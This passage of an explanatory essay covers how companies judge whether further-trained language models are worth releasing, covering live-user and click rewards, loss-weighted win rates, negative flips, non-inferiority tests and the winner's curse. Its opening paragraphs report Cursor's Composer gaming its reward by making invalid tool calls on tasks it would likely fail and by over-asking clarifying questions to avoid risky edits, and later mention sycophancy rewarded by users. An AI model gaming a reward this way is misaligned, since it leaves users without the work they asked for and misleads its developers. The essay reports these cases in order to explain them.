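Before it learned from live users, Composer was trained differently from an RLHF chat model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training the next version with reinforcement learning on simulated coding tasks, with rewards for solution quality, coding style and communication. If Composer 1.5 had similar training, as the post on real-time training suggests, then the A/B test was a stacked comparison, measuring what live users added to a model that reinforcement learning had already improved. But the earlier training relied on simulated tasks, so live users had more to teach the model about what people want than they might have if annotators had already compared its answers.

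Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded training examples in which a tool call was invalid. Suppose success earns 1 point, failure loses 1, and the model succeeds 30% of the time. Attempting the task then earns −0.4 on average, while a discarded example carries no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

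In another case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't discourage asking too many. Cursor's engineers noticed that the share of replies containing edits was falling sharply, and they changed the reward. Avoiding risky edits could also improve the first measure in the table, because users will keep more of an agent's edits if it attempts only safe ones. The number of completed requests per user would be a useful check, but the post doesn't report it.

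Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes gaming the reward a greater risk but also harder to hide. Users trying to get work done will object to a model that cheats, so each attempt serves as a bug report. This is plausible for code, because faulty code causes trouble sooner or later, but less so for flattery, which users may reward. Even at Cursor, engineers caught the excessive questions by watching a measure of behaviour, not because the reward fell.

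### Clicks as the reward

Clicks are more plentiful than heart reactions, and some products exist largely to attract them. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an ad-writing model that Meta trained on past click rates in a single offline round. In a 10-week test with 34,849 advertisers, it raised click rates by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3% (p = 0.03), compared with a model that had only learned to imitate selected ads. Both models were built on Llama 2 Chat.

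*InitGen* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, September 2026), a production report, comes closer to testing repeated updates. It trained a small language model that suggests queries when people open Xiaobu, the assistant on OPPO phones. The existing model had already gone through SFT and KTO, a preference-training method that uses examples labelled good or bad instead of pairs. For each user, the model generates five queries and the app shows at most three. *InitGen* labelled the set good if the user clicked at least one query and bad otherwise.

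In a randomised test, the complete new system raised the click rate on suggestions from 0.95% to 1.61%, a relative gain of 69%. Users of the old system clicked 36,263 of about 3.81 million suggestions, and users of the new one clicked 72,328 of about 4.49 million. Shi and colleagues report no confidence interval. Treating every suggestion as independent gives a margin of about 2 points either side of the 69%. The true margin is wider because each user sees many suggestions, but chance can't plausibly explain a gain of this size.

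Much of the gain did not come from fresh feedback. Shi and colleagues added four changes one at a time and ran an A/B test after each.

| Change | Relative increase in click rate |
|---|---|
| Adding location and profile information | 11.6% |
| Giving less weight to groups of users who click often | 5.7% |
| Giving more weight to clicks, or their absence, on suggestions that another model ranked highly | 19.6% |
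| Updating the model daily on recent interactions | 20.1% |

The four increases compound to 69.4%, almost exactly the increase measured in the test of the complete system. This agreement makes it less likely that one of the separate results was a fluke. If the last increase applies to the final click rate, daily updates raised that rate from about 13.4 to 16.1 clicks per thousand suggestions.

The second change addresses the fact that, for most user signals, a minority of users supply much of the feedback. Giving less weight to groups of frequent clickers raised the click rate by 9% among people who had clicked less than average, and by only 1% among the others. Meta's hearts may have the same problem, because users give them to just one reply in a thousand.

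OPPO's daily updates continue training the current model instead of starting over, so their 20.1% gain measures what live feedback adds to a model already trained on preferences. But those earlier preferences were clicks rather than annotators' judgments, so the baseline isn't an RLHF model in the usual sense. The test also had no control arm that received the same number of extra updates on old clicks.

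*SalesLoop* (2026) reports a 160-day test of reinforcement learning from sales results in two Chinese provinces, where conversions rose by 4.7% (p = 0.047) and 8.7% (p = 0.002). Production tests this long are still uncommon outside advertising and recommendation. The system ranks potential customers for sales staff rather than writing answers, but its reward is harder to game than a click because a conversion means that someone bought an expensive product.

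## When is a gain too small, or too costly in losses, to matter?

A company might reject a further-trained model for three reasons: its tests haven't shown a gain, the gain is real but worth less than it cost, or the new model improves many answers but makes enough others worse to cancel the benefit. More testing can establish whether a gain exists, but it won't make a small gain larger or fix the answers that got worse.

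Small rater studies often fail to detect real gains. If raters compare answers to 100 prompts and call half of them ties, a true lead of 5 percentage points will be statistically significant only about 11% of the time. Large live tests can detect gains that may be too small to matter. With five million users in each group, a rise in the next-day return rate from 10% to 10.04% is statistically significant, although it amounts to one extra returning user per 2,500 users.

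### Weighing wins against losses

Net preference treats a worsened answer as exactly as important as an improved one. If a worsened answer costs k times what an improved one gains, the value of the new model is

value = w − k·l

where w and l are the win and loss shares. The value is zero when k = w/l, so this ratio is the break-even loss weight. The table applies the formula to Baidu's comparisons with its RLHF model.

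| Per 100 prompts | RLHF+RLHB | RLHF+RLHBC |
|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses | 19 and 6 | 22 and 15 |
| Answers whose grade changed | 25 | 37 |
| Value at k = 1 | +13 | +7 |
| Value at k = 2 | +7 | −8 |
| Value at k = 4 | −5 | −38 |
| Break-even k | 3.2 | 1.5 |

A company that minds losses twice as much as it values wins should therefore reject RLHF+RLHBC, despite its higher win rate.

Weighting the losses also makes the result less certain. The standard error of the value is

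SE = √[(w + k²·l − (w − k·l)²) / n]

With about 250 prompts, as inferred earlier, RLHF+RLHB's value at k = 2 is 7 points, give or take 8. The result is therefore not clearly positive at k = 2, although chance could hardly explain it at k = 1. The break-even weight could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 5.6.

A single k is also crude because it gives a fall from excellent to bad the same weight as a fall from good to medium. A company that grades its answers can avoid this by assigning a value to each grade and averaging the differences.

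### Negative flips

A negative flip is a test item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) measures the rate of negative flips as a share of all test items, while *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) counts only the items that the old model got right. Suppose the old model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the new one answers 66, with 8 negative flips. The rate is 8% by the 2020 definition and 13% by Sheng and Lu's.

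A small average gain can hide many flips. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tested small versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and its successor, Qwen 3, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, asking each question ten times. Accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7%. Qwen 3 did better on 15.3% of the questions and worse on 12.7%, counting only changes too large for run-to-run variation to explain. In at least half of these cases, accuracy on the question changed by 90 percentage points or more, from almost always wrong to almost always right or the reverse. The break-even k is only 1.2. Qwen 3 gained in economics, physics and psychology but lost in law, so a law firm might have preferred the old version.

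Some apparent flips are due to chance. When Cacioli tested a pair of Llama models with a single run per question, a quarter of the observed changes were within normal variation, and the single run missed 42% of the reliable changes. Lucky guesses add more false flips on multiple-choice tests. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) gives the example of a four-option test on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. The model seems to have forgotten 10% of the answers, but correcting for guessing reduces that share to about 6%.

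Qwen 3 was a new model generation, and another round of preference training on the same model should be less disruptive. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved the tasks it targeted without noticeable drops on others, whereas supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting. But in the Meta experiment described earlier, online preference training lowered Llama's MATH500 score by 12 points, so a company can't assume that its update is harmless.

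How much these flips matter depends on how people use the model. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, argue that users form expectations of what a model can do and are dissatisfied when an update violates them. Some have learned to work around a particular mistake, so replacing one wrong answer with another can annoy them too. This is a reason to set k high for a coding assistant or an automated process built on tested prompts. In web search, where many queries never recur, few users would know that the old model's answer was better, so k should mostly reflect the harm a bad answer does.

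Developers can reduce negative flips but not eliminate them. Echterhoff and colleagues add a training stage that pulls the new model towards the old one's predictions on words the new model gets wrong. This cut negative flips by up to 40%, for example in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This also loses some of the new model's improvements, and only one of the three cases they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a test of 164 programming problems, or about three problems.

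### How to set the smallest worthwhile gain

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes the usual business case as a "champion-challenger" test, in which a company with a well-tuned default needs to know whether the challenger is better by enough to repay the cost of switching. The company should work out that threshold before it sees the results, so that nobody can adjust it to fit them.

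Suppose a company estimates that each point of net preference is worth $200,000 over the six months before it replaces the model. The costs below are invented, except for the cost of the labels, which matches the data contract in Lambert's example.

| Cost of one round of online alignment | Amount |
|---|---|
| New preference labels | $500,000 |
| Training and engineering | $150,000 |
| Extra serving cost, because answers are longer | $50,000 |
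| Risk of a serious regression (5% chance of a $2 million loss) | $100,000 |
| Profit from the best alternative use of the same effort | $200,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 |

Dividing $1,000,000 by $200,000 gives a smallest worthwhile gain of 5 points. The regression item covers rare failures that the test prompts would miss, like the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. The item should exclude ordinary cases where an answer gets worse, because the loss weight k already accounts for them.

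The threshold for a release is lower once the company has trained the model, because it can't recover the money it spent on labels and training or the time that could have gone into another project. Only the serving cost and the regression risk, $150,000 in total, still count against a release, so any gain above 0.75 points would justify one. The 5-point threshold still applies when deciding whether to run another round.

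The value of a point is the hardest figure to estimate. A company with enough rater results and A/B tests from past releases can compare the two. Otherwise, a guide on the statistics blog Casual Inference suggests asking the people responsible whether they would switch for a gain that is obviously too small, then for one that is obviously large enough, and narrowing the range to find where their answer changes.

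A threshold is useful only if the metric is worth improving. For example, making a search engine worse can increase the number of searches, because people have to try again. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) describes how Bing weighs revenue against measures of user experience, such as how often people come back. Optimizing for revenue alone would favor filling the page with advertisements.

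### Comparing the result with zero and with the threshold

The decision rule needs two 95% confidence intervals, one for net preference and one for the loss-weighted value. The company should adopt the new model if the whole interval for the loss-weighted value is above the threshold, and keep the old one if the whole interval is below it. If the interval includes the threshold, the test is inconclusive. Net preference helps explain the outcome, as these invented results show for a threshold of 5 points and k = 2.

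| Prompts | Wins, ties, losses | Net preference | Value at k = 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 24%, 70%, 6% | 18 (14 to 22) | 12 (7 to 17) | Adopt |
| 100 | 20%, 68%, 12% | 8 (−3 to 19) | −4 (−20 to 12) | Gain not shown to exist |
| 4,000 | 5%, 93.5%, 1.5% | 3.5 (2.7 to 4.3) | 2 (1 to 3) | Real but too small |
| 2,000 | 34%, 44%, 22% | 12 (9 to 15) | −10 (−15 to −5) | Real but offset by losses |
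| 600 | 16%, 80%, 4% | 12 (9 to 15) | 8 (3.5 to 12.5) | Real, but may be too small |

In the last row, a larger test could settle the decision. If the win and loss rates stayed the same, a test of about 1,340 prompts would bring the lower end of the interval up to 5. If the larger test would cost more than a wrong decision, the company should go by the estimate and adopt the model.

A company can also stop testing without showing that a gain exists, provided the whole interval for the value is below the threshold. An interval from −1 to 2 points is one example.

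By this rule, Baidu's RLHF+RLHB model passes a 5-point threshold at k = 1, where its interval is about 7 to 19 points. At k = 2, the interval is −1 to 15 points, so it is unclear whether the model passes.

### "Not significant" does not mean "no difference"

A non-significant result doesn't show that two models are equally good, because a small test can easily miss a real difference. This applies to the model pairs that Jiang and colleagues call "statistically equal".

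An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin within which a difference would be negligible, say 5 points either way. The test then assumes that the true difference is outside the margin and looks for evidence against that. At the 5% level, the models pass if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5. (The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at 5%.)

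A study with 250 prompts and 30% of comparisons decisive can't show that a difference is negligible even if wins and losses are equal, because the 90% interval would extend 5.7 points either side of zero. If half the comparisons are decisive, a study of two equally good models needs about 1,700 prompts for an 80% chance of showing this. Only a large study can make a good case that an effect is negligible. For example, *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports high-powered tests suggesting that rounded shapes have minimal to no effect on click-through rates.

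For safety, only a decline matters, so the company can use a non-inferiority test, which checks whether it can rule out a decline larger than a set margin. Suppose the old model breaks safety rules on 2.0% of test prompts, the new one on 2.1%, and the company will tolerate a rise of at most 0.5 percentage points. With 5,000 prompts per model, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rise is 0.57 points, so the new model fails. With 10,000 prompts per model and the same rates, the limit is 0.43 points, so it passes.

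Many teams check only that safety has not become *significantly* worse, which is easier to pass with fewer prompts. With 200 prompts per model, a rise in violations from 2% to 4% would not be significant. A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that any rise is smaller than a set margin, so even a safe model will fail if there are too few prompts. With a one-point margin, both versions Meta trained on Love reactions would have failed however many prompts it used, because violations rose by 1.4 and 1.3 points.

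*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify combines such tests into one recommendation. Success metrics have to improve, and guardrail metrics have to pass non-inferiority tests. Spotify also checks every metric for signs of harm and verifies that the experiment ran properly, for example that the two groups are the expected size.

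Success metrics and guardrails need different corrections. If an improvement in any one of several success metrics is enough to approve an update, the company needs a stricter threshold for each test, such as one set by the Bonferroni correction described earlier. Guardrails don't need this correction because a harmful update has to pass all of them. But requiring updates to pass every guardrail can also block good models. If a harmless update has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent guardrails, it has only a 51% chance of passing all three. To raise that to 80%, the company needs samples large enough to give the update about a 93% chance of passing each one.

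### Why measured gains shrink

Luck inflates the measured gains of the updates a company chooses to release, just as it does for the best of many checkpoints. This bias, known as the winner's curse, is worst for results that only just reach significance. For Meta's chat characters, V10's depth lift of 3.8%, give or take 3.5, is therefore much more likely to be an overestimate than V11's lift of 18.2%, give or take 2.5.

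Berman and colleagues note that when the existing version is already well optimised, most new versions will have no effect. This may be true of an RLHF model that has been through several rounds of improvement. If only one update in ten truly helps, 1,000 tests with 80% power would produce 80 genuine wins and about 22 false ones. With 20% power, there would be only 20 genuine wins and the same 22 false ones, so more than half the apparent wins would be false.

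Companies can correct for the bias by shrinking each estimate towards what past tests make plausible. If the true effects of earlier updates were centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a new test measures a gain of 6 points with a standard error of 2, the usual formula halves the estimate to 3:

shrunken gain = measured gain × v / (v + SE²)

Here v, the variance of the true effects, is 4. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, adjust v for each experiment so that unusually large results shrink less. Their method would give about 4.3 points in this example. In a test on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples, it reduced the average gap between the original estimate and the repeat by 21%, from 0.128 to 0.101 percentage points.

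Correcting an estimate can make it more variable, and Berman and colleagues warn that a company may then be unable to tell whether the challenger is worth releasing. In their simulations, no method was best for every purpose, but the uncorrected estimates worked well for choosing the winner. A company can therefore use the uncorrected estimates to pick a model, then run a new test to measure how much better it is.

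Stopping a test early creates the same bias. If a team checks the results once a day for a week and stops as soon as the difference is significant, two equally good models will appear to differ about 17% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The team also tends to stop on a lucky day, so the gain it reports is too large. It should fix the length of the test in advance, or use a method designed for repeated checks. Casual Inference recommends stopping when the estimate is precise enough, whatever the estimated effect is.

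Some gains fade because users try a new feature out of curiosity and then lose interest, which is called a novelty effect. With a primacy effect, early results instead understate the gain because people attached to the old version need time to adjust. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) proposes a way to estimate the long-term effect. A simpler check is to plot the lift by the number of days since each user first saw the new model. If the lift is still falling when the test ends, the average for the test period overstates the long-term gain.

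Selective reporting can make a useless update look good. With 20 independent metrics and no true effect, there is a 40% chance at least one will show a significant improvement. Naming the main metric before the test prevents the company from choosing the most flattering one afterwards.

### Do many small gains add up?

One reasonable objection is that a threshold of 5 points would reject many small improvements that together might transform a product. Twenty gains of 1% compound to 22%. *Trustworthy online experiments* (2024), a practitioner's summary of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's book, notes that successful changes usually bring small gains. Nie and colleagues likewise aimed for incremental improvements to Meta's characters that would accumulate.

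But costs accumulate too. If each round gains 1 point but costs as much as 5 points are worth, twenty rounds lose more money than one round does. Small gains are worth collecting when each update is cheap, as it may be for a company that already has an automated system like the one behind OPPO's daily updates. In the earlier example, a round that costs $100,000 needs to gain only half a point. The objection is therefore a good reason to calculate a separate threshold for each kind of update, but not to drop thresholds altogether.

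The gains must also last and be independent of each other. Two updates that both make answers warmer may achieve little more than one. A later round can also undo an earlier one, as when preference training on chat erased Llama's gains in mathematics. Small losses can add up too. If a company allows each of eight updates to lose half a point on a guardrail, it could lose 4 points without failing any test. It should therefore compare each new model with a fixed older version as well as with its predecessor.

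Adding up the published lifts is a poor way to measure the total improvement, because counting only the significant experiments inflates it. *MUSE* (2025) cites Lee and Shen (2018) on this problem. Suppose a company tests 100 updates that have no effect, each with a standard error of 1 point. On average, between two and three will show a significant gain by chance, with a mean of about 2.3 points. Adding up those gains would give a false total improvement of nearly 6 points.

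Small gains are easier to detect together than one at a time. If half the comparisons are decisive, detecting a half-point gain with 80% power takes about 157,000 prompts. Ten such gains add up to about 5 points, and detecting a gain of that size takes about 1,570 prompts. A company that has kept its old models can measure the combined gain by running last year's version on today's prompts and having raters compare it with the current one.

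This comparison doesn't show how people's habits change over months. To measure that, the company needs a long-term holdout, a small group of randomly chosen users who stay on the old model while everyone else receives each update. If ten updates each showed a 2% lift in activity, together they would compound to 22%. If users who received the updates are only 9% more active than the holdout group after a year, more than half of the claimed gain is missing because of luck in the original tests, fading novelty or overlap between updates.

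Holdouts are less precise than their total number of users suggests, because most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. If a company with a million users holds back 2% of them, and activity varies between users with a standard deviation three times the average, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that the 22% was wrong, but not to tell a true gain of 9% from one of 6%. The company also has to keep the old model running and give it any urgent safety fixes, which slightly change the baseline.
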